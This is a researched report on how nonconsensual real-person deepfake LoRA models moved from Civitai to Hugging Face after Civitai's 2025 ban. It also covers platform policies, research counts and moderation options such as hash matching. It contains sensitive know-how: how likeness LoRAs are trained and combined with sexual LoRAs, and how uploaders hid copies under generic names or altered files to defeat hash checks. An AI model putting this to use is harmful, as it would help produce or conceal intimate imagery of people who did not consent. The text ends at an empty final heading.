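# 404 Media's reporting on real-person deepfake models moved from Civitai to Hugging Face

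## Civitai and its May 2025 ban on models of real people

In July 2025 the journalist Emanuel Maiberg reported that Hugging Face, one of the most widely used sites for sharing AI models, was hosting more than 5,000 models built to generate images of specific real people. Users had copied them from Civitai, another model-sharing site, which had banned such models in May under pressure from payment processors (companies that handle a site's card payments and can refuse to serve it). Most of the models depicted female celebrities, and Maiberg's 404 Media article, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, linked them to the making of pornography without the subjects' consent. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face likes to portray itself as the ethical AI company, and in 2024 a group of its executives had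 written in Teen Vogue that nonconsensual deepfake pornography, which uses authentic-looking synthetic images or videos of identifiable people, must end.

404 Media is an independent, reporter-owned technology news site. Maiberg and three other former staff members of Motherboard, Vice's technology section, founded it in August 2023. Its coverage of Civitai, one of its first subjects, is mostly about nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images, including AI-generated ones, made or shared without the consent of the person shown.

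### The two repositories

Civitai and Hugging Face are model repositories, sites where users upload and download model files. Hugging Face serves every branch of machine learning. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reported that Hugging Face held over 1.2 million models at the time of the study, including over 50,000 that turned text into images.

Civitai, which specializes in image generation, went online quietly in late 2022 from Boise, Idaho. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) identifies its web interface as the main novelty. Large thumbnails showed what each model could produce, and logged-in users could rate, like and comment on models and images. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month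 in November 2024. The site has its own currency, Buzz. Users buy it at 1,000 to the dollar, spend it on generating images on the site, and pay it to one another as tips and rewards.

Visitors could find a model of a given person more easily on Civitai, where uploaders could attach searchable tags such as "Celebrity" and usually put the person's name in the title. Hugging Face had no comparable range of tags.

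### How a LoRA adds a likeness to a base model

A base model is a general image or video generator, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. Developers train one by adding random noise to a great many pictures and having the model learn to remove it, guided by a text description. The trained model can then turn noise and a new description into a new picture. Its weights, a very large set of numbers arranged in matrices, store what it has learned. The developers of Stable Diffusion and Flux let anyone download the weights, so users can run and alter the models on their own computers without the developers' oversight.

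A base model may be able to draw a convincing woman but not a particular one. Teaching it her face by adjusting every weight would take a lot of memory and computing power. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less of both, and the small file it produces is also called a LoRA. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the person training the LoRA leaves W fixed and creates two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), where r, called the rank, is small. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, and the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W.

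A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the trainer adjusts 131,072 numbers, less than one percent of the original. BA can express only a restricted kind of change. This is usually enough for a face, because the base model can already draw skin, hair, lighting and expressions, and the LoRA only has to steer it toward one individual.

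In a common version of the procedure, BA begins at zero, so the model at first behaves as before. The training software then uses captioned pictures of the subject to adjust A and B until the model reproduces that person. The finished file contains only the added matrices and does nothing without a compatible base model. According to online guides that Hawkins and colleagues consulted, training for Flux requires 20 to 30 images, fewer than someone with an ordinary social media account has usually posted. The guides also list a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and a training time of as little as 15 minutes.

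Because a LoRA is added to the base model's weights, users can apply several at once. If one file supplies B₁A₁ for a person's face and another supplies B₂A₂ for a sexual act, a user can run the base model with W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ and adjust the strength of each. Both files need to fit the same base model, but their makers don't need to coordinate. The combination can produce bad results because both files alter the same layers, so users experiment with the settings until it works.

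A real-person model is a model file made to generate images or video of one identifiable person, and neither its training pictures nor its page need contain sexual content. Before the ban, Civitai prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context" and offered a form for people who wanted their likeness removed. But the rules applied to images on the site, including the samples that advertise a model. Hawkins and colleagues called this a loophole, because a model without explicit sample images did not strictly break the policy, whatever users made with it off the site.

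### What researchers counted

Hawkins and colleagues wanted to measure how many real-person models the public could download. They worked from metadata (titles, tags, descriptions and download counts) and, for ethical reasons, generated no images themselves. Through Civitai's programming interface, they collected every model with the "Celebrity" tag up to December 2024. These 34,439 models had been downloaded 14,908,183 times in total, and 80 percent carried the LoRA tag. Some of the subjects were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In all, 2,804 people had uploaded the models. Half of them had uploaded only one, and one user had uploaded 975.

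The researchers labelled by hand 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants from both repositories, leaving out those with few downloads. Just over 2,000 targeted an identifiable person, and 96 percent of those targeted women. That percentage comes from this smaller set, in which the researchers judged gender from names, though it often appears beside the figure of almost 35,000 models. It probably holds for the larger set as well, since 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models depicted women.

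In the hand-labelled set, Civitai had 1,884 of these models before the ban and Hugging Face had 197. The release of Flux in August 2024 seems to have sped up their creation. By December 2024, 44.3 percent of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai were of real people.

For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), University of Zurich researchers Wagner and Cetinic gathered metadata from across Civitai for 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models, covering late 2022 to the end of 2024. Based on the age ratings Civitai assigns to each image, the share of new images rated "not safe for work" rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. The category is broad. In their breakdown by gender, Wagner and Cetinic include everything above the lowest rating, from revealing clothing to explicit sex. They also note that automatic classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often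 than pictures of men. Still, it is hard to attribute such a steep rise over two years to classifier error alone.

Wagner and Cetinic counted real-person models using a different marker, Civitai's own "person of interest" flag, which appeared on 33,804 files, or 15 percent of the LoRAs and similar add-on files in the data. To identify the subjects, they extracted names from the file titles and had three language models supply each person's country, gender and profession. They kept an entry only if at least two models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on gender, then merged the files that depicted the same person, which left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. The most common countries were the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The method can identify only people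 with a public record, so an unknown number of private individuals are missing from the list.

The two totals, 34,439 and 33,804, are reassuringly close, since one depends on tags that uploaders chose and the other on a flag in Civitai's records. Neither study could show what people did with the files after downloading them, and the main evidence on that is journalism.

### 404 Media's investigations, 2023 to 2024

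In 2023, 404 Media published its first long investigation of Civitai, *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*. The article described users combining models of real people with pornographic ones, and its reporters said they had seen the resulting images on Civitai, on its Discord server and elsewhere. Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told them that the threat had spread from people with a large digital footprint to people with a modest one.

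By mid-October 2023, Civitai had introduced "bounties", which let users offer Buzz for a model or image made to order. Many of the early requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and at least one was for a private person with no significant public presence online, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*. An influencer targeted by a bounty told the reporters she did not know what she could do about it. In November, it became public that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Civitai. Civitai issued a press release minutes after a reporter asked about the investment, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Key Platform for Deepfake Porn*.

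OctoML, which ran the servers behind Civitai's image generator, was the first business partner to leave. Leaked internal messages showed that people at OctoML believed some of the output "could be categorized as child pornography". After 404 Media published this in December 2023, OctoML first blocked sexually explicit images and then ended the relationship. Civitai told its users to complain to OctoML and looked for a replacement. It also added safeguards, including a filter that rejected prompts pairing certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. When reporters tested the filter for 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, it blocked some names but not others. The filter also covered only the generator on Civitai's site, so anyone could still download the models and run them elsewhere.

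In August 2024 Civitai prohibited bounties for depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and found 323 that asked for a real person, 289 of them for a woman. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, although it is hard to tell from a harmless-looking request how a likeness LoRA will eventually be used. Civitai's standard notice for requests involving real people, which told users to keep to work-safe images and explained how the person could ask for removal, was missing from 10 of the 24 sexual requests. Bounties for real people continued after the prohibition, and some were still on the site when the researchers wrote up their results in 2026. Civitai did not reliably enforce the rules it announced, at least where enforcement reduced activity on the site and nobody outside was pressing for it.

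### The payment dispute

Civitai later wrote that in April 2025 it had to add several content categories to its moderation system to meet the needs of payment processors. The new rules banned depictions of incest, self-harm, various bodily fetishes, hypnosis and guns pointed at people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Models of real people stayed on the site, but Civitai stopped creators from earning money on them and made them harder to find.

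These concessions failed to keep the processor. On 20 May, Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that card payments would stop that Friday. The processor left on 22 May, a day early and, Civitai said, without warning. The cutoff hurt the site's income because users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for Buzz, the currency they spend on generating images, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* explains. Civitai urged users to buy Buzz in bulk or take out a year's membership while they could. It promised cryptocurrency and bank transfers as stopgaps and said it had enough money to operate for months.

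Civitai blamed the processors' attitude to risk, writing that some payment companies treat generative AI sites as high risk, especially sites that allow mature content from users, even when the content is legal and moderated. Commenters asked why Civitai would keep the new rules if they had not satisfied the processor. Civitai replied that it had needed the rules even to open discussions with specialist processors, and that reversing them would rule out card payments in the future.

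### The ban and the reasons for it

The ban followed within days. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) is dated 22 May, the day its card payments stopped, though 404 Media dated the announcement to Friday the 23rd. Civitai said it would remove all models and images depicting real people, whether celebrities, influencers or private individuals, and whether the content was sexual or not. The ban covered even images with the mildest ratings and fan art of film characters with an actor's face. Uploaders would have "a short period of time" to retrieve their files.

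Civitai gave two reasons for the ban. It said the change was required to continue talks with specialist payment partners and had to be completed that week. It also cited tightening laws in several countries, naming the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law on nonconsensual intimate imagery that President Trump had signed a few days earlier. The payment talks explain more, because they account for both the deadline and the ban on harmless portraits, which a law against intimate imagery would not by itself require. They also mean that Civitai was trying to make itself acceptable to a new payment processor, not to satisfy the one that had just dropped it.

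Wagner and Cetinic, who revised their paper after the ban, observed that Civitai presented the decision mainly as regulatory compliance and did not acknowledge the underlying ethical problem. The announcement supports this observation. In it, Civitai wrote of the "value of likeness content", sympathized with frustrated creators and said it was working with industry partners on ways to verify consent, which might eventually allow models of real people to return.

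Users who opposed the changes complained that payment companies were acting as censors. Processors are unelected and don't have to explain their decisions to a website's users, yet by withdrawing service they can force a large site to remove material that no court has found illegal. 404 Media's reporters, who had exposed abuse on Civitai, were also uneasy about this. Their July 2025 article *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described the processors as the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online.

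The objection is strongest for the April rules, which dealt largely with drawn or invented scenes, and for the part of the May ban that covered satire and innocent fan art. It is much weaker for the models at the centre of the dispute, because their subjects had not consented and Civitai had known for at least a year and a half how people were using the models. Its own measures in that time had not restricted downloads. A payment company brought about the ban in a week, after the reporting, the loss of OctoML and the site's written policies had failed to do so. The company acted for commercial reasons, which could just as easily have led to a different result.

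### The immediate effect

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after changing its policy, according to figures that Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media. That is well above both earlier totals. But users were uploading almost 2,400 a month by the end of 2024, and five more months at that rate would account for most of the difference.

In 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, published a few days after the announcement, Maiberg predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, at least for a time. Members of a Telegram channel devoted to such images were urging one another to save what they could, and some complained that the models were already gone. Maiberg doubted that the setback would last, since the models' original creators still had their files and could upload them to Civitai's competitors. He also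 saw a gap in enforcement, because an automated system may recognize a film star but cannot tell that a new upload depicts a real woman few people have heard of.

In July, one of those competitors, the image-generation and model-sharing site Tensor.Art, announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic models and depictions of celebrities, again because of payment processors. 404 Media reported that people who made such models were running out of easy places to host them. By then, users who had begun archiving Civitai's models in May were moving them to Hugging Face.

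## How the models reached Hugging Face and how Maiberg traced them

### The archiving campaign

In May 2025, Civitai users began organizing on Discord, a group-chat service, to save the site's models, after Civitai indicated that it would have to change its content rules, 404 Media reported. The effort sped up once Civitai announced the ban later that month. Only the original uploaders could retrieve files during the short period before removal, so anyone who wanted another person's model had to have a copy already or find someone who did.

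Archivists put the copies on Hugging Face. In July the Discord channel still had hundreds of members, who were finding and reuploading models that Civitai had removed. Some shared a program, also hosted on Hugging Face, that transferred Civitai models there in batches.

Some of the archiving infrastructure was older. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied 23,947 image models made for purposes that the major model repositories prohibit or restrict. One of the eight sites they covered is an archive that works much as Maiberg described. Of the harmful models it added in April 2025, 79 percent came from Civitai on 24 April, just after Civitai tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers were moving to a less moderated site, but it seems more likely that the archive imported the models in bulk, since every harmful model they found there was copied from another site. They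 classed only 935 models in the whole dataset as likenesses of real people, so the April spike is weak evidence of when real-person models reached Hugging Face.

### Generic names and an outside index

Each upload on Hugging Face has a folder and a page, where the uploader can add a description called a model card. The archivists gave their folders generic names such as "LORA" or "Test model". Visitors could not tell from the page that a file generated images of a real person, and searching for a celebrity's name did not bring it up.

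The missing information was on a separate website that the archivists had built. Its page for each model gave the name, sample images and links to one or more mirrors, or copies hosted somewhere other than the original page. A moderator who looked only at the files on Hugging Face would therefore have seen little to act on.

Maiberg wrote that the uploaders were "seemingly trying to hide" what the models were for. The evidence about their intentions is mixed. Transformer examined the same material later in July and found dozens of models with sexually explicit file names. It also found that a few accounts had uploaded much of the collection, and that one of the most prolific uploaders mentioned the archive project in a public profile.

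Wang and colleagues, whose data run to May 2026, followed the archive's links for harmful models of all kinds. The links led to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, in 942 folders belonging to 424 accounts. Of these folders, 62 percent had no model card and another 18 percent had an empty one. Only 12 percent carried Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" label. More than a third contained over 100 model files, and two contained the same set of 9,982 files. People who upload on this scale may leave descriptions blank to save time, but the files are still hard to find without the index.

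### The parallel move to Tensor.Art

Many Civitai users and model creators moved their models to Tensor.Art, which had a "Civitai Import" feature for this purpose. On 11 July 2025, Tensor.Art announced that it would disable the import feature and that restrictions on pornography and celebrity likenesses would take effect within 72 hours. It asked creators to say whether their models were safe for work so that it would not restrict harmless ones by mistake.

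Tensor.Art cited regulators as well as the card companies' requirements, and said the controversy over real people on Civitai had spread to it through the import feature, according to 404 Media. It told users "This is not the end" and said it was looking for compliant ways to restore the hidden content.

Tensor.Art's "temporary" restrictions seem to have lasted, at least in part. The revised version of *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left Tensor.Art out of a May 2026 search for suspect models because the site was actively moderating. But enforcement was incomplete. By the end of that month, Wang and colleagues had counted 781 harmful models on the site, 297 of them marked as copies from Civitai. Their definition of harmful includes the use of copyrighted characters, and they did not report how many of the models depicted real people.

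Tensor.Art said the restrictions were necessary so creators could keep earning money on the site. Because creators earned money there, card companies could pressure the site. Neither 404 Media nor Transformer reported similar pressure on Hugging Face.

### From a spreadsheet to the mirrors

Maiberg couldn't identify the copies on Hugging Face by their file names, so he used data from Wagner and Cetinic, who had collected Civitai's metadata before the ban. They gave him a spreadsheet of the real-person models that Civitai had since deleted. It listed each model's name, the link to its old Civitai page and its SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length code computed from the file's contents.

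Maiberg entered this data into the archivists' index. If they had saved a model, the index showed what it was and linked to its mirrors. He followed the links to Hugging Face and found more than 5,000 models there. The spreadsheet established that the files came from Civitai.

Maiberg does not say that he downloaded the copies and computed their hashes himself, so the match between each deleted model and its mirror depends on the archive's records. The records were probably accurate in most cases, because the archive's users relied on the same links to get the files. Transformer also used the index and found real-person models on Hugging Face.

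### What a hash can identify

A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits and usually appears as 64 characters. It depends only on the contents of the file, not on its name, its folder or the account that uploaded it. An exact copy of a deleted Civitai model therefore has the same hash as the original, even if someone has renamed it "Test model".

Two different files are extremely unlikely to share a hash by accident. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷. Among n different files, the probability that any two match by chance is roughly n²/2²⁵⁷. For a billion files, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁰.

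A host could run this check more directly than a journalist can, because it already has the files. It can hash each file, including new uploads, and look for the hash in a list of those for models that other sites have removed. A list of 50,000 hashes at 32 bytes each takes only 1.6 megabytes. In this case the list existed, since Civitai had the hashes and Wagner and Cetinic had collected them. Wang and colleagues recommend that model repositories share hashes of prohibited models and notify one another of removals. A match would show only that another site had removed the same file, so the host would still have to decide whether its own rules prohibited it.

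Hash matching fails when a file changes, because altering a single bit produces a completely different hash, even if the model still generates the same face. Training a new LoRA on the same photographs or merging a LoRA into a base model also produces a file with a new hash. Wang and colleagues found 63 models whose developers reported merging LoRAs in this way.

A hash list would work well against bulk reuploads of unchanged files, but a determined uploader could get around it by altering the files. To catch altered copies, a host would need to work out what a model can depict, either by running it or by analysing its weights. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) is about this harder problem.

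### Five thousand of at least fifty thousand

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 real-person models, and Maiberg found about a tenth of them on Hugging Face. He did not report how many entries in the spreadsheet he looked up, so the rest may include models he never checked as well as models the index did not list.

Some of the remaining models probably disappeared because nobody saved them. Others may be on people's own computers, in private channels or on other sites, as Wagner and Cetinic pointed out when they revised their paper. Hugging Face may also have had copies that the archivists had not indexed, and the campaign was still going on when Maiberg published his article. His figure is best read as a minimum for what Hugging Face was hosting in July 2025, and it does not show that only a tenth of the models survived.

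Real-person models also reached Hugging Face in other ways. In July, Transformer described one that had been there for almost five months, so someone uploaded it well before the ban. Kamachee and colleagues later credited this finding to Maiberg and applied it to several of the reuploaded models. But the reupload campaign started only in May, so none of its copies could have been online for five months by July.

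A search by name would have missed most of what Maiberg found. Before the ban, Hawkins and colleagues counted 197 real-person models on Hugging Face by searching model names for "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" and judging each result from its name and description. This method was sensible for openly labelled models, but it would not have found a folder called "Test model", and someone reading that folder's empty page would not have identified the model either.

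Wang and colleagues used both approaches. They found 621 harmful models on Hugging Face through keyword searches and 3,820 files there through the archive's links. The comparison is rough because the figures count slightly different things, and both cover all kinds of harmful model, but the gap is large. Keyword searching may also explain why they found only 935 real-person models across eight sites. They took their search terms from the sites' lists of prohibited content, and such a search could easily miss a model titled with just a person's name. The total of 935 is therefore not evidence that the number of real-person models had fallen since Maiberg's count.

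### The link to NCII

404 Media gave no download figures for the copies on Hugging Face and did not trace any image to one of them. Maiberg linked the models to NCII based on who they depicted and on his earlier reporting about how people had used such models when they were on Civitai.

He also acknowledged that a model produces sexual content only if someone uses it that way, and that some models could have legitimate uses. For example, two of the reuploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might want them for satire. The inference that people used the models to make NCII is strong for the collection as a whole, but it doesn't establish how anyone used a particular file.

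Most of the LoRAs that Transformer discussed had file names or descriptions showing that their makers intended them for use with pornographic image generators. Transformer chose these LoRAs as examples for an article, so they do not indicate what share of the 5,000 had the same purpose.

It is also unclear how many people downloaded the copies. The 197 openly labelled models that Hawkins and colleagues found on Hugging Face had about 78,000 downloads a month in total, which shows there was demand for real-person models on the site before the campaign. But that figure can't be used to estimate downloads of the disguised copies, because visitors could find the labelled models with an ordinary search, while the copies mainly reached people who knew about the index.

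The best evidence of later use comes from the anonymous forum 4chan. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, followed a board where people ask others to make sexual images of specific individuals. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected 4,216 working links to models. Publishers described 1,451 of these models as sexual, and 864 of those were LoRAs of a particular person. Nearly all of these LoRAs depicted one of 492 female celebrities.

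Almost 99 percent of the sexual models came through a single archive of models removed from other sites, which the researchers chose not to name. The original host had deleted 63 percent of the models shared through that archive at least once, but people could still download them. This shows that people in a community that produces NCII were sharing archived models months after the ban. However, Cui and colleagues did not match individual images to specific LoRAs or report how many of the archived files were on Hugging Face.

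Real-person models also account for only part of the abuse they observed. About 56 percent of the sexual images and videos they identified depicted people who were not celebrities. For these targets, users can often use tools that need only a single photograph rather than a LoRA of the person.

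## Hugging Face's rules and what it removed

### The 2023 policy and consent

Hugging Face had no content policy when it began hosting models. Its first terms of service, from May 2021, required content to be lawful and not misleading, and let the company remove anything it found concerning. In 2022 a YouTuber uploaded a language model trained on posts from 4chan's politics board, after using it to post more than 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first suggested keeping the model up but adding more warnings and removing the features that let visitors run it in a browser. Staff eventually blocked access to it completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*.

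The company published a content policy that August, with rules for comments and discussions. It offered only a public discussion for models and datasets, with no criteria for judging them. A revision in June 2023 put models under the same restrictions as everything else on the site. It also listed what staff would consider: where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

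In the "Consent as a Core Value" section of *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face wrote that the policy aimed to address consent in what users see and in "how people's identities and expressions are represented". It also wrote that it preferred users and uploaders to resolve conflicts together, with staff "intervening only when necessary".

By August 2023, Hugging Face's list of restricted content included two rules on consent. One covered sexual content used or created "without explicit consent of the people represented", and the other covered any content published without their explicit consent. Hawkins and colleagues, who quoted both rules in their May 2025 paper, thought many of the real-person models they had found on Hugging Face probably broke the rule on sexual content, because of suggestive usernames and descriptions. They thought all of the models probably broke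 the broader rule, because none of the model cards they examined mentioned consent.

### The wording in 2026

ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms, had recorded no change to the policy between its first capture and its last, on 21 October 2026. The sexual content rule is now shorter. According to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, it prohibits "Sexual Content used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", without specifying whose consent. The extract also includes a ban on any sexual content involving minors and a privacy rule, which gives publishing someone's home or email address as an example.

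The broader rule against publishing content without consent does not appear in that extract. The extract has gaps, but Maiberg also found nothing in the policy in July 2025 that explicitly prohibited models of real people, so Hugging Face seems to have dropped the rule by then. If so, it removed the rule that most clearly covered the Civitai copies around the time they were arriving, or shortly before. There is no evidence that the two events were connected.

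The policy is dated 10 April 2025, but that date doesn't reliably show when the wording changed, because the text includes a duty that Australia's online safety regulator described as new in November. The regulator, eSafety (2025), announced that month that Hugging Face had changed its terms after it raised concerns about compliance. Before uploading a model, users must now take steps to minimize the risk that people will use it to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce this requirement once it learns of a breach, whether from a user's report or from its own safety work. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The new duty doesn't cover sexual images of adults, so it doesn't apply to most of the models Maiberg found.

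The policy also allows Hugging Face to moderate kinds of content that are not on the list. When it does so, Hugging Face writes, "we hold consent as a core value" (quoted by ConductAtlas). Hugging Face could use this clause to remove a real-person model with no sexual label, but the clause does not require it to. Its sanctions include removing content, disabling access to it, and suspending or closing accounts.

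### Why two reports read the policy differently

Maiberg wrote that no rule explicitly prohibited models of real people. About a week later, Transformer wrote that all the material it had found violated the policy. The two accounts mostly concern different files, so they don't necessarily conflict.

The models Maiberg reported on were mostly the copies with neutral names, whose pages gave no sign of a sexual purpose. Many of those Transformer reported on had sexually explicit names and were in a folder that also held models for generating sexual positions. At least one was explicitly for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, so it also fell under the ban on sexual content involving minors.

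*Moderating Model Marketplaces* explains that a host can judge a model by its developer's intent, by known misuse, or by what people could do with it. Intent is the easiest to check, because a moderator can often infer it from a title or description. Transformer's examples failed the test of intent. The argument against Maiberg's unlabelled files depended on how people had used them before and what the files could produce, which takes much more work to establish.

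The rule's wording adds to the difficulty. Sexual content "created without explicit consent" most naturally means a picture or video, whereas a LoRA is a set of numbers that someone may have trained on ordinary portraits. The policy also applies to models, so Transformer's reading is reasonable for a file that its uploader labelled as pornographic, but the rule is harder to apply to a file called "Test model".

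GitHub, the software hosting site, explicitly bans projects that are designed for, or in any way encourage, using synthetic media tools to make NCII. Its reviewers consider how a project is configured and marketed. Transformer's examples would clearly break such a rule. Reviewers would still have to judge the unlabelled copies, but they could consider the archive's index as context.

Maiberg also compared the models with Hugging Face's published principles. The company's Ethics & Society group lists "Consentful" as one of six categories of ethical machine learning work, and explains that consentful technology supports the self-determination of the people it affects. A model made from a woman's photographs without her knowledge is hard to reconcile with this, but moderators do not enforce the categories as rules.

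### The response in July 2025

Hugging Face did not answer multiple requests for comment from 404 Media, including questions about whether and how it planned to moderate the models. The models were still online more than a week after the article appeared, according to Transformer.

Shortly before publishing their own article, Transformer's reporters sent Hugging Face the addresses of all the models they had reviewed. Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications, replied that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines", including content that people reported. She asked the reporters to flag any such content on the site or email the details to the safety team. She did not answer when they asked whether the company was looking for the models itself, or why it had not acted since 404 Media's article.

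By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed some of the listed models, but Transformer did not report how many. One that remained was a video model of the same actress, with a description that referred to a film released when she was 15. Its file name did not mention pornography, but it was in a directory with many models that were clearly for pornographic use. Hugging Face staff had received a link to the file, which was in a category where the company's policy allows no exceptions for sexual content. The company may have decided that the file was not sexual, but it gave no explanation.

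Hugging Face had also not banned the few users who had uploaded much of the collection. Transformer briefly checked the same accounts and found many more models clearly intended for making deepfake pornography of celebrities and influencers. The reporters said they would send those models' addresses to the company too.

### What Transformer found in June 2026

Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, published on 25 June 2026, reported that one user was hosting more than a dozen LoRAs made for generating nude images of people in and around US politics. The people depicted included a former member of Trump's cabinet, a prominent woman in the White House, sitting members of Congress from both parties and one of the country's top judges. Others were well-known commentators and former leaders, some from outside the United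 States. Many were women close to the Republican Party or the political right. Transformer withheld all but one of the politicians' names because the others had not spoken publicly about being targeted.

The names of these files showed that they were for use with a model that people mainly use to generate pornography. None had an age gate. Hugging Face has a "not-for-all-audiences" tag that shows a warning when someone opens a tagged page, but Hugging Face explains that visitors can dismiss the warning with one click or turn such warnings off in their settings. The tag wouldn't have resolved the problem of consent, since it only warns the viewer.

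The site also still hosted many LoRAs for making pornography of female celebrities, including some of the best-known women in entertainment and many who had become famous as teenagers. Since the previous July, Hugging Face had removed the model with the teenage-looking likeness, and some or all of the content had gone from the accounts that Transformer had identified. But most of those accounts still appeared to be open. The policy allows the company to close accounts, so it seems either to have decided that removing files was enough or not to have considered the accounts.

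Transformer sent Hugging Face the links to the new files, but the company did not reply before publication. Earlier that month, Delangue had announced that he was visiting Washington to talk to policymakers about open-source AI.

The two investigations show that Hugging Face removed files after journalists pointed them out, and that similar files were easy to find a year later. They don't show whether the total had risen or fallen, because Transformer did not count the models systematically either time. It is also unclear how many models Hugging Face removed because of reports from other people.

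### The case for acting on reports

When Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that more than 18 million people used the platform to share over 3 million models. At one minute per model, a reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to check them all. The 5,000 models that Maiberg found would be less than 0.2 percent of the total. Wagner and Cetinic, who criticize the platforms, accept that Hugging Face's enforcement "necessarily relies on reporting mechanisms and moderation at scale".

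Unlabelled files take even longer to review. To learn whom one depicts, a reviewer would have to run it and guess which words trigger the likeness. The organization AI Forensics ran nine image-editing tools to test them in July 2026, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). Testing every upload would be a far larger job.

Models of real people also have lawful uses, such as satire, which a ban as broad as Civitai's would rule out. The law did not clearly require Hugging Face to go that far. Transformer noted that in July 2025 neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned distributing tools for making NCII, although sharing the images was illegal in both. By June 2026 the UK had passed legislation against such tools, but it was not yet in force.

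### The case against relying on reports

A system based on reports depends on the people harmed being able to find the material, and most of the women depicted in the archived models could not. A search for their own names would not turn up the disguised copies, so they would need to know about the archive's index. Famous people may have staff who can check it, but an influencer with a few thousand followers probably does not.

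Most people who know about the index want to use the files and have little reason to report them. This leaves journalists and researchers to report them. Transformer argued that a company worth $4.5 billion should not depend on journalists to find material that clearly breaks its rules.

The arguments from scale and neutral names are also much weaker for the files Transformer found. Their names mentioned a pornographic image generator, so a simple text search could have given Hugging Face a list of files to review. It could also have checked the other uploads of any account that had already broken the rules, as Transformer did in July 2025. Neither step would have required staff to run a model or inspect millions of pages.

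Hugging Face's partner Protect AI already scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading, according to eSafety's public guide *Hugging Face*. These scans show that the site's size does not rule out automatic checks. The same scanner would not solve the deepfake problem, because malicious code is easier for software to recognize than a person's likeness, but matching hashes against a list of deleted Civitai models would have been a simple check to add.

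Civitai's record is some evidence that a host can enforce a rule before anyone complains. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for making child sexual abuse material, and removing roughly five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, and concluded that takedowns can be effective when a platform enforces its rules proactively. But the number of blocked uploads does not show how many others got through under misleading names.

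Hawkins and colleagues also proposed banning repeat uploaders, since a small group makes many of the models, and requiring evidence of consent before a site hosts a model of a person. Hugging Face could easily have banned the accounts that Transformer identified, although their owners could have opened new ones. A consent requirement would help most with openly labelled models. It would do little about the archived copies unless Hugging Face also searched for them, because an uploader who hides whom a model depicts can also leave out that it depicts anyone.

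## The 2026 audit and the dispute over who is responsible

Maiberg and Transformer investigated files that people download and run themselves. Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, web apps that let visitors run a model in the browser. In the summer of 2026, the European nonprofit AI Forensics audited these apps. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, reported that most of the leading image-editing models they tested would undress a person in a photo, and that hardly any popular Space had a filter to stop this.

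### Why image editors matter

An image editor alters a picture according to a written instruction. A real-person LoRA depicts only one subject, but an editor takes the face from whatever photo the user supplies, so one editor works on anyone. If Hugging Face deleted every real-person model, its visitors could still use an editor to alter photos of real people.

Editors are also easier for a moderator to check than unlabelled LoRAs, because any photo and a plain instruction will do.

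AI Forensics found some of its evidence without any testing. Users had posted comparisons of undressing services on Hugging Face, scoring them on how well they preserved the person's face, on anatomical accuracy and often on cost. Bouchaud and Semenzin likened these posts to a shopping guide. The posts are ordinary text, which any platform can search for and remove.

### The code review

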